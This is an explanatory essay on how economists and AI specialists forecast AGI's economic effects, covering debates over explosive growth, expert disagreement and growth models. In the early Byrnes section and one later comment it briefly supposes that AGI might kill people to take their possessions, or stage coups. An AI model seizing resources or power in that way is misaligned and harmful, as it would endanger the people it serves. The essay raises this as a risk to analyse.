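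Many economists would agree with much of this. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and one of Byrnes's critics mentioned Wikipedia and unpaid housework, which GDP already misses. The critic added that AGI would have to transform many industries to transform the world, and that real GDP would capture this. That seems right for robot factories that build more robot factories, but less clear for software that costs almost nothing. Either way, someone who forecasts 3% growth may still expect a lot to change. The point is also a problem for Byrnes, because anyone who predicts an economic explosion and then discounts GDP loses one of the few ways to check the prediction.

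Byrnes considers his last point, about trade, the most important. Introductory courses teach the proof that two parties both do better by trading than by keeping apart, but he observes that killing people and taking their possessions can be more profitable still. He describes AGI as a new intelligent species that would eventually be faster, smarter, better coordinated and more numerous than humans. Someone who knows the history of colonialism would ask what such a species wanted and who had the weapons, but an economist who has learned to think of AGI as equipment may not.

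An economist can fairly reply that the theory of trade assumes secure property and makes no prediction about what happens without it. Whether an AI would want to seize anything depends on how developers train it, and economists have no special knowledge of that. Some economists also take the danger seriously. Charles Jones, whose growth model appeared earlier, has written about the risk of extinction, and by one LessWrong contributor's account he thinks the world should spend about thirty times as much on safety research as it does. But an economist who teaches introductory courses partly supported Byrnes. In his experience, students do many exercises on the gains from trade, but the courses at most mention that a trading partner could use those gains to acquire dangerous power.

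### Taking sides among AI specialists

In the comments, Byrnes objects to economists who treat it as obvious that AGI won't arrive soon. He has no quarrel with those who say that AGI would have wild consequences but that they don't expect it soon. AI specialists disagree about whether and when AGI will arrive, so economists who dismiss it are taking sides in a technical dispute outside their expertise. Byrnes believes that those who dismiss it even over periods longer than about thirty years are siding with a shrinking minority of specialists.

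Byrnes's example is Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Byrnes says it assumes, without discussion, that the next ten years will bring no new techniques far beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Those models did not exist ten years earlier. He thinks the assumption is legitimate but should be stated in the paper's first sentence. This is a reasonable request, and it applies equally to economists who assume that AGI will arrive within ten years, since that assumption is also disputed.

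Several commenters thought that Byrnes had mistaken a different forecast for faulty reasoning. One argued that economists leave out AIs that start businesses or stage coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of such things, or inclined to do them. Another thought the disagreement was really about whether superintelligence is plausible in the next decade or so, and pointed out that most academics in every field doubt it. Byrnes did not accept that timing explained the disagreement. He argued that people already plan around what climate change may do by 2100, so someone who truly expected superintelligence in fifty years would find that it dominated their picture of the future, and most academics who dismiss it show no sign of this.

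Byrnes agreed that economists are not unusual. He thinks many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken, and that military people tend to treat AGI as just another weapon. This makes his title harder to defend. If experts in every field picture AGI as a version of whatever they already study, training in economics may affect only the form the mistake takes. As one commenter said, Byrnes had not shown that studying economics produced the blind spot. His evidence was what economists had written and told him. He had not compared them with similar people who studied something else, or with the same people before they studied economics.

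Byrnes suggests that training misleads economists by teaching them, over years, that certain things do not happen in real economies. AGI would make those things happen, so economists conclude that the idea of AGI must be confused, whereas Byrnes would conclude that the rule has an exception. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that economists are wrong, and they could easily tell a similar story about people who work on AI risk for a living. C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are, and called it "Bulverism". Byrnes used the word himself when he decided that this part of the argument was not worth much more effort.

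Some economists made this criticism of their own profession. The professor with the hardware and software framework said that Byrnes had described almost exactly how he feels when he talks to colleagues. The teacher of introductory courses finds the economists around him less able to grasp AGI than people picked more or less at random. He blames the two centuries in which economists correctly told a worried public that machines lead to better jobs, even as tractors replaced most farmers. Those machines extended what a person could do, and he thinks his colleagues have not noticed that AGI would replace the brain. Such criticism carries more weight from economists than from outsiders, though economists who read LessWrong are hardly typical. Another commenter found the post uncharitable and pointed to the growing number of economists who work on transformative AI and to a summer course on it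 at Stanford.

### Why economists reject explosive growth, according to Shulman

Carl Shulman, who has written about digital minds with Nick Bostrom, gave a similar but more detailed diagnosis a year earlier. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he said that the vast majority of economists say "no way" to the idea of 30% annual growth, even though most of their own growth models imply it once AI can do all the work, and then went through their objections.

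The biggest group of objections involves the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheap, and spending shifts to the industries that have not improved. Farming once made up most of the economy but is now such a small part that better farming adds little to growth. Whatever AI could not do would become more important in the same way, and economists often suggest this would include marketing, management or entrepreneurship. Shulman replies that people do these jobs, so an AI that can do everything people do can do them too. When pressed, some economists say that such a technology is too far from today's to be interesting. Others had unknowingly assumed that AI would fail at many jobs, and a few of them changed their views considerably once they considered an AI that could do everything people do.

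He thinks even a real Baumol effect would arrive too late to prevent enormous growth. If the one thing AI cannot do makes up 1% of the economy, everything else has to expand enormously before that 1% becomes the main constraint. A society could avoid getting much richer only if its members had very peculiar tastes, and he gives the example of people who care about nothing except time with the original *Mona Lisa*.

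Some economists accept the prospect of artificial minds but not of capable robots. Shulman points out that most wages do not pay for lifting and carrying. AI could direct human workers through their phones until there were enough robots, and animals show that capable bodies are physically possible. A sceptic who expects slow growth would have to show that machines take years to produce their own replacements, which is an engineering question. Chip factories take years to build, but according to Shulman, manufacturers expand cautiously because they fear that demand will fall and because engineers take a long time to recruit and train. With AGI, demand would be enormous and engineering skill plentiful.

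The standard growth models follow from the same premise. They usually hold the workforce roughly fixed, while investors add capital until another machine is no longer worth buying. If investors can also buy labour, in the form of AI and robots, that limit on investment no longer applies.

The objection Shulman takes most seriously is that some processes need a certain amount of time however many workers or machines are available. Pregnancy and childhood limit human population growth to about 4% a year, and a crystal that takes weeks to grow could similarly hold up a factory. He has looked for a process that would stop fast growth and has not found a good candidate, but he invites suggestions. This is probably the weakest part of his case, because one such process in any essential industry would be enough to refute it.

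Other objections rest on what people want. Shulman mentions a claim that nobody would hire a robot nanny. He answers that the robot would be available day and night, know the child well and never lose its temper. If incomes were roughly equal, parents who insisted on a human would also have to work about an hour for every hour of care they bought. This last point depends on equal incomes, because very rich owners of AI could afford plenty of human servants. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* examines whether people might keep paying for human work and accepts that wages could still fall to zero. It also separates labour's share of total income from what typical workers earn. A few highly paid performers could keep the share above zero while most people earned very little. A preference for human workers matters a great deal for wages, but it would not obviously stop robots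 from building more robots.

Companies might also hesitate to put AI in charge. Shulman expects them to do it anyway, because managers earn high salaries and firms that kept slower human bosses would lose money. Where the law required a human decision, he expects that a person would approve whatever the AI recommended. He makes a convincing case that companies would be under pressure to hand over control, but it is much harder to say how long institutions could resist.

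Like Byrnes, he also thinks economists' habits mislead them. They look at growth over recent decades and pay less attention to how much it has accelerated over thousands of years. They extrapolate from the past effects of computers, although until recently all the world's chips did far less computing than all its brains. They have spent their careers correcting students who think that machines cause mass unemployment, and he suspects this has left them with an "allergic reaction" to the idea that AI could do every job. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who trained in economics, recognised this.

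### Assumptions from a human economy

Another critic on LessWrong complains that economists write about the world after AGI as if nothing fundamental had changed. An economic model, he says, reduces an immensely complicated reality to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but choosing what to include is difficult, and economists learned to do this in economies run by humans.

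Economists generally assume in their models, for instance, that only people consume. If AIs owned property and spent money on their own goals, that spending should presumably count too. Economists also tend to treat people's preferences as fairly stable and leave it to other disciplines to explain where they come from. The critic compares humans living among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old with her parents, who can change what she wants by explaining things or showing her something new. Property rights raise a similar problem, because they are often just entries in a database and hold only as long as a state can and will enforce them. Counting the participants in a market also becomes difficult if an AI can copy itself or merge with another.

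His best example concerns comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better than they are at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because time she spends typing is time she can't spend on surgery. An AI could start another copy of itself to do the typing, and would pay only for running the copy. The principle would still hold, but it is consistent with human wages at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, when the trouble of dealing with a person might outweigh the value of the work.

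The critic supposes that a forecast rests on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and that an error in any one would overturn the result. The forecast then has a 0.6% chance of holding. The arithmetic is correct but the premises are slanted, because the assumptions are probably related and many conclusions would survive the failure of several. One commenter, who made much the same objection, agreed that assumptions matter but wanted to see a model whose conclusion actually failed. He also doubted that AI consumers would weaken predictions of explosive growth or of a falling share of income for workers by much. The critic criticised Acemoglu's paper and an essay co-written by Trammell, and praised Korinek for avoiding these mistakes.

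### Faulty models or an unused premise

These critics make two different charges, often in the same paragraph. The first is that economists' models are wrong for a world with AGI, because they treat AI as ordinary equipment or assume secure property rights. The second is that the models may be adequate but economists do not put AGI into them. The LessWrong critic makes the first charge, while Shulman mostly makes the second, as does Byrnes when he criticises Acemoglu.

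The second charge is easier to test: ask an economist to assume AI that does every job, including management and physical work, and see whether the forecast changes. Restrepo made that assumption and found that the expansion of computing power would drive growth, so training in economics did not prevent him from following the premise through. Testing the first charge takes more work, because a critic has to identify an assumption that AGI would break, replace it, and show that the conclusion changes.

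The two charges are also in tension. In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Clancy noted that growth of 20% a year for ten years would fit about ninety years of ordinary progress into a decade. If he is right to distrust growth models that far from ordinary conditions, economists cannot use them to rule out explosive growth, and Shulman cannot rely heavily on them when he says that they predict it.

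## The view that no single discipline is expert on the question

Growth models are economists' main tool for judging a takeoff. If these models are unreliable far from ordinary conditions, that does not make AI researchers any better at judging one. Some people therefore think that nobody is an expert on claims about AGI as a whole, and that most people who speak confidently about them are speaking outside their own field.

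### Trespassing in both directions

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines experts who judge questions in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

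Celebrities are the most visible trespassers, but Ballantyne thinks ordinary researchers also trespass, because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. For instance, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. A claim about an AGI takeoff is also hybridized.

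In Ballantyne's account, experts need enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack one or both. An economist who announces that AGI is fifty years away usually lacks evidence. She may be good at reading trends, but she probably hasn't followed what current systems can do or which tests measure it well. An AI researcher who predicts mass unemployment more often lacks skill. He knows the systems and can look up employment figures, but he may not know how to work out what effect the systems will have on employment.

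Suppose 100 translators produce 1,000 documents a week, and AI lets each of them work twice as fast. If lower prices lead clients to order 1,500 documents, 75 translators can do the work. If clients order 2,500, the work takes 125 translators. Labour economists know how to estimate which is more likely. But if AI can translate without any help, the extra orders create no jobs for translators. AI researchers are better judges than economists of whether AI can do that.

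Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident unless they have a good defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. An AI researcher might say this of economics, because economists have only studied economies run by humans. Ballantyne accepts this defence when the other field is astrology, but he warns that outsiders are bad at recognising a worthless field. A second defence is that the experts' own evidence settles the matter, for example that benchmark scores are rising too steeply for the economics to be important. Ballantyne would ask why, in that case, well-informed people still disagree. A third is that the experts' skills work equally well in the new field. He would want to see a record of good judgement there, just as one would want to hear a classical pianist who claimed to play jazz.

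Ballantyne thinks experts may investigate whatever they like, and he suspects that they have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions. He objects to experts holding confident opinions outside their own field, but he thinks they can earn the right to one by learning the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. Robin Hanson, as a former computer researcher, has a similar claim to speak about both economics and AI.

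Experts who can't do this can answer narrower questions instead. Ballantyne counts "if" claims as part of an expert's own field, so an economist who says "if AI can do every job by 2040, wages will fall" is not trespassing, even if she has no idea whether AI will be able to. Clancy and Besiroglu argued about growth on this basis. But narrower questions often need several fields too. For instance, how fast an economy would grow if AI did all the work is partly a question for robotics engineers.

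The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, and asks who gets to define the boundaries. His summary is unfair, but his question is good. Nobody has assigned takeoff to any field. AI companies can treat it as a technical matter and economists as a branch of growth theory, and neither has an obvious right to exclude the other.

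In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley defend some trespassing more directly. They argue that outsiders can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But trespassers also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. An economist who forecasts AGI for 2070 would meet this condition only if she knew that many AI specialists expect it much sooner and had thought hard about why. This rule is more practical for AGI than requiring mastery of every relevant field, which hardly anyone could achieve. It also fits Steven Byrnes's request that Daron Acemoglu state his technical assumptions openly.

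### Choosing between rival experts

Most people who hear an economist and an AI researcher disagree about takeoff can only decide whom to believe. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested five kinds of evidence that a novice could use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each of them. In this dispute, arguments and interests help somewhat, but the other three help little with the claim as a whole, partly because Goldman had in mind two rivals in the same field.

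Novices usually cannot check an expert's premises or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices can still compare how two experts handle objections. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against mistaking polish for knowledge, since a well-coached witness can also sound impressive.

This test would leave a novice undecided about the AI-Foom debate, because Hanson and Yudkowsky each had replies to most of the other's main points. It works better on experts who don't engage, because a reader needs no training to notice that a reply doesn't answer the question. For example, an economist who is asked about AI that can do every job might list the mistakes that chatbots make, or an AI researcher might respond to a worry about electricity supply by citing benchmark scores.

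Counting experts looks easier, but Goldman argued that agreement adds nothing when one expert simply follows another. Let H be a hypothesis, and let x and y mean that experts X and Y believe it. Their agreement changes the odds on H by this factor:

P(x, y | H) / P(x, y | not H) = [P(x | H) / P(x | not H)] × [P(y | x, H) / P(y | x, not H)]

The last bracket equals 1 if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose a novice starts with even odds on AGI by 2035 and hears a prediction of it from an expert who is twice as likely to predict it if it is coming as if it is not. The novice's probability rises to 67%. A second expert of the same quality who reached the same view independently raises it to 80%. If other people merely follow the first expert, it stays at 67%, however many of them there are.

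Economists share textbooks, and AI researchers share employers and conferences, so a thousand experts in either profession do not hold a thousand independent opinions. Surveys can make the problem worse. Fisher and Severini criticise the polls that Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and because people who think AGI is a silly topic are less likely to reply.

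In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument and says its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if he is right, a head count would not settle this dispute, because an AI researcher's opinion about when AGI will arrive and an economist's opinion about growth should not be counted together.

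Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman regards them as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their methods and accepts their basic facts. Neither a doctorate in economics nor one in machine learning certifies knowledge of both labour markets and neural networks. But credentials help a novice decide whom to ask about each part of a claim.

Interests are easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People whose employers raise money on the promise of AGI have a comparable reason to say it is near, so a novice can fairly discount their claims somewhat. Motives are not always so simple. Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, accuses some executives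 who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect them from competitors, but he has his own AI investments to protect. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google the same month he signed a public warning about extinction. Academic economists usually have less money at stake, but they may be attached to the models they built their careers on. Goldman notes that outsiders have trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares.

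He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Ordinary people cannot predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Nobody yet has a record of predicting what follows AGI. Forecasters do have records on nearer questions, such as benchmark scores, but success there may not carry over to predicting growth or employment.

### Beliefs about how technology changes

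Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, think experts would still disagree about AGI even if they all had the same technical knowledge. They divide the debaters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Both camps have to take positions, knowingly or not, on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove any of these positions.

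The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological progress will level off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, in which rapid growth gives way to a plateau. But he thinks each new technology starts a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole is exponential. Modis expects progress as a whole to level off too. In the usual mathematical form of an S-curve, the growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where y is the level reached so far, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate without a ceiling. At a twentieth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95% of r. It is therefore very hard to tell from early data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

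People have made bad forecasts with both kinds of curve. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. According to Fisher and Severini, use in the United States was around 92% when they wrote and still rising. Modis had called his forecast only notional.

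Fisher and Severini conclude that public debate about AI needs many more philosophers of history, science and technology, along with political theorists and specialists in the theory of knowledge. They partly blame universities for the shortage, because scholars who could have studied technological change over very long periods often dismissed the subject, especially when the questions came from the technology industry. As a result, people outside universities developed their theories with little academic criticism.

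This argument is persuasive about forecasts that cover centuries, but less so about the next ten years. People can consider whether AI will do most office work by 2035 without a theory of world history. An employer has little reason to care whether a machine is truly intelligent if it does the job. Even whether innovation will accelerate depends partly on things people can measure. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining AI progress depends on numbers that AI companies could publish. Fisher and Severini themselves accept that the public has good reason to defer to specialists on technical questions, such as whether current methods can keep scaling up.

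### Who knows about diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more specific reason to limit the authority of people who build AI. They think knowing how well a model performs is very different from knowing how useful it will be or how quickly people will adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Inventors develop new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovators turn these into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion starts with early users, who might make simple apps with the editor, and continues as people adapt to what the technology allows. He says evaluating models does not show whether products are useful.

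*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so some of its successes were cases that doctors already suspected. Someone who knew how hospitals work might have spotted this problem sooner than someone who knew how to train the model.

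Narayanan and Kapoor find that organisations in many fields adopt AI methods decades after their invention, largely because of safety concerns. These organisations rarely use even random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, and do not use transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. If this is typical, AI researchers have no special authority on how quickly AGI would spread. Economists who study adoption, and people who run hospitals or power companies, have better evidence.

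In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim, because they ask people only to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The claim is much stronger when applied to AGI, which might help with its own adoption. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AGI would spread through society in under three years and a 50% chance that it would do so in under ten. Its author thinks that AI might become extremely good at organising its own spread, but that regulation might hold it back.

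### A field that does not exist

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that no field was devoted to forecasting AI that would transform society. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had produced a series of technical reports on the subject. Researchers needed some neuroscience to compare AI systems with brains, and ethology, the study of animal behaviour, to compare them with animals. Other estimates drew on growth economics, probability theory or the history of AI hype, and no job or credential covered all these subjects.

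Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared it to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because people who build a technology have only "part of the picture", and forecasting is a separate activity from building. He also doubted that the subject would fit well into a university, because he thought forecasting AI was more like predicting who will win an election than explaining how governments work, as political scientists do.

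Karnofsky thought people should act without waiting for such a field. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He argued that if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently, it would have been a very bad idea to spend decades building up climate science before trying to cut them. Open Philanthropy had asked economists, machine learning researchers and other outside experts to review most of its main reports. Some reviewers disagreed with significant points, but Karnofsky said none of these disagreements showed that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. This is only mildly reassuring, because Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews, and experts are unlikely to have reached a consensus on a subject that has no field of its own.

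Karger and colleagues' survey and the NBER conference on transformative AI have since filled some of the gap, but most of the people involved still belong to other fields.

### Insiders and mixed panels

No one is expert on the whole question, but some people know more about parts of it than others. AI companies test models before releasing them, so some of their staff have evidence about the next systems that outsiders lack. Goldman compares a novice who hears rival experts with a juror who hears rival eyewitnesses and can ask whether each was really at the scene. By that test, company staff are better witnesses on unreleased models than most economists. Their advantage is large for forecasts about the coming year, much smaller for forecasts about 2040, and slight for predictions of how hospitals will adopt AI. Outsiders also find it hard to check what insiders say they have seen, and many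 insiders have money at stake.

Inviting more disciplines creates a different problem, which is how much weight to give each person. Fisher and Severini want a wider range of experts but offer no rule for this. Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance of explosive growth on the assumption that Clancy and Besiroglu used, and it averages its members' answers. The result will depend largely on who is chosen. If the only members are Besiroglu, at 65%, and Clancy, at 15% (the middle of his range), the average is 40%. Adding three people who agree with Clancy would lower it to 25%, while adding three who agree with Besiroglu instead would raise it to 55%.

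Ballantyne suggests that experts can avoid trespassing by working with colleagues from the other field. He admits in a footnote that this leaves open how outsiders can tell whether a colleague's evidence is representative. An AI researcher who consulted Acemoglu about growth would get a very different answer from one who consulted Anton Korinek.

Asking experts only about their own part of the claim would avoid some of these difficulties. Economists would not be asked when AGI will arrive, and AI researchers would not be asked how quickly hospitals will buy it. But someone would still have to choose between Acemoglu and Korinek and combine the answers, and that person would be working outside their own expertise in almost every field involved.

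## Whether growth models still hold when labour can be manufactured

Economists with very different forecasts about AI often start from nearly the same equations. They fitted those equations to economies in which all labour came from people and firms could not manufacture more of it. AGI would remove that limit. The effect on growth would depend on a few parameters, and economists have good estimates of only some of them.

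### Ideas and the people who find them

In most modern growth theory, incomes keep rising because people keep discovering better ways of doing things. Ideas are unusual because everyone can use them at once. Any number of people can write programs in Python, for example, whereas each extra person in a building leaves less room for the others. Besiroglu, in the debate with Clancy, credits this insight to the economist Paul Romer.

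A common equation for the production of ideas is

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The constant δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if earlier ideas make the next ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ones have already been found.

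Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × S^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate can hold steady only if research effort keeps growing. When effort grows at a rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of

g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

A country can raise the share of its people who do research for a while, but eventually the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. When researchers are human, long-run economic growth therefore depends on population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think this prediction fits history fairly well, since the fastest long-run growth in output has been of the same order as the fastest growth in population, at about 3% a year.

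Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research productivity halves every 13 years (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, 2023). Research effort therefore has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep incomes growing at a constant rate. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) takes values of λ = 1 and φ = −2 from Bloom and colleagues. With these values, technology grows a third as fast as research effort, or about 1.8% a year, which is close to the historical American rate.

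### When technology supplies the researchers

Suppose AI does the research instead. If engineers find a way to run an AI researcher on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to technology, so S = k × A for some constant k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × k^λ × A^(λ+φ)

When λ + φ equals 1, technology grows at a constant rate with no growth in population. When the sum is below 1, growth slows down. When it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and technology reaches infinity on a definite date. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate g, that date is

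t = 1 / [(λ + φ − 1) × g]

If λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and technology initially grows 2% a year, then λ + φ = 1.5 and technology reaches infinity after 100 years. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Technology takes 50 years to quadruple, then reaches 100 times its starting level in year 90 and 10,000 times in year 99. Its growth passes 30% a year only in about year 93. No real economy could reach infinity, so the result means that growth would accelerate until a limit missing from the equation, such as land or energy, stopped it.

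Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2 for the American economy, which sum to −1. With these values, AI researchers still multiply as technology improves, but not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Starting from the same growth of 2% a year, technology only slightly more than doubles in a century, and by then its growth has fallen to 0.4% a year. At a steady 2%, it would have risen about sevenfold.

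So if AI researchers met the same difficulties that human researchers meet across the economy, this loop would not sustain itself. Research on algorithms could be different, because φ can differ between one field and the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining AI progress, a + b × c > 1, is essentially the same inequality, with *a* in place of φ and *b* × *c* in place of λ. In September 2026 they roughly estimated that AI research was below this threshold, though they thought it was getting closer. Crossing it would mean that algorithms improve ever faster, but we could not infer from that alone what would happen to GDP.

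### Building workers as well as ideas

The loop above runs on a fixed stock of chips, but a growing economy could also build more of them. Tom Davidson made this the centre of his case for explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth accelerated for much of history because larger populations had more ideas, and those ideas supported still larger populations. This cycle broke around 1900, when rising incomes in richer countries stopped leading to larger families. If machines could do the work of people, investment in them could restore it. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI.

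Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where K is all capital, including the computers that run AI workers. Society invests part of its output in more capital and part in research. Growth becomes explosive when

λ / (1 − φ) + β > 1

They use Bloom and colleagues' estimates to put the first term at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68 for the sum to exceed 1. A second factory, identical to the first and with identical AI staff, should produce as much as the first, which would make β equal to 1 and the sum 1.32. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, but capital can now double without any new ideas. The extra output pays for more research, so even a slow flow of ideas is enough to make growth accelerate.

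The Foundation for American Innovation objects that models of this kind are too sensitive to β. In the simplest version, growth eventually dies away if β is slightly below 1 and becomes infinite if it is slightly above. That criticism mostly does not apply to Erdil and Besiroglu's version, which tolerates a β well below 1. A stronger objection in the same essay is that the first term might not stay at 0.32. Ideas for making better pizza do not necessarily help anyone make hamburgers, and people who have had enough pizza will want hamburgers. If the first term fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9. The author expects AI to bring a possibly dramatic but temporary speed-up, but finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

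Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth might not need new ideas. They set technological progress to zero and let the economy invest in ordinary capital and AI workers. At a saving rate of 20%, growth passes 30% a year if an AI that can replace the average American worker costs less than about $15,000 in computing hardware and electricity. They estimate that such an AI would cost about that much, based on 2023 chip prices and a common estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

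That is close to the limit. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which the same source gives as a possibility, the cost becomes $150,000 and society would have to save its entire income. An economist derived the limit, but the answer depends on neuroscience and on how efficient AI software becomes. The cost may fall over time, because the price of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, $150,000 would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies, which they find hard to predict.

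Restrepo's conclusion looks calmer. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. An economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, but not more supplementary work. With AGI and enough computing power, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power does. If AGI also does the science, the growth rate of output is multiplied by 1 + 1/(1 − φ) in the notation used here, which makes it a third faster at φ = −2. Restrepo stresses that none of this leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time.

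Restrepo's model still allows explosive growth. By the figures he cites, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If it kept growing at that pace, economic growth in his model would fall just short of the 30% threshold without automated science and reach about 40% with it. The model also rules out infinite growth by assumption, because he sets the growth rate of computing power from outside the model, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let a richer economy buy more chips. Which treatment is more realistic depends on how quickly people, or machines, can build chip factories and power stations.

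### The tasks that remain

These results all concern AI that can do every task, or every essential one. If it can do only most tasks, the remaining ones may hold back the rest. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one task can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to the others, firms cut their relative use of it by only about 5%. Tasks with an elasticity below 1 complement each other, so a great deal of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

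Suppose AI takes over a share s of tasks, measured by their share of costs. Let z be the amount of work done on those tasks and x the amount done on the rest, with both starting at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / [(1 − s)/x + s/z]

If the AI's tasks become free and unlimited, z goes to infinity and s/z falls to zero. If the rest stays as it was, x is still 1, and output can rise at most to 1/(1 − s) times its starting level. This ceiling is 2 when s is 0.5 and 10 when s is 0.9, and there is no ceiling when s is 1.

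At other values of the elasticity, σ, the ceiling is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The ceiling also rises if workers and equipment move from the tasks AI has taken over to those it hasn't. The table gives the highest multiple of present output in each case.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 0.5, with workers and equipment moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
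| 2% (about the share of software in US output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| One third (half of what the economy pays to labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

In the software row, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5, which surprises people who watch AI write code. They use the second row for AI that does all cognitive work, which they roughly assume accounts for half of labour income. Even then, output rises by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. The history of computers offers some support for results this small. According to Conversable Economist, a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American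 incomes have kept growing at about 2% a year.

The last two columns show why other economists are unimpressed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, and they regard values below about a third as implausible. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is below that, but it measures the elasticity between tasks. The two elasticities need not match, because firms that face high wages can hand another task to machines. With 90% of tasks free, the ceiling on output is anywhere from 2.7 to 1,000 times its present level, depending on the elasticity between tasks, which economists have not pinned down.

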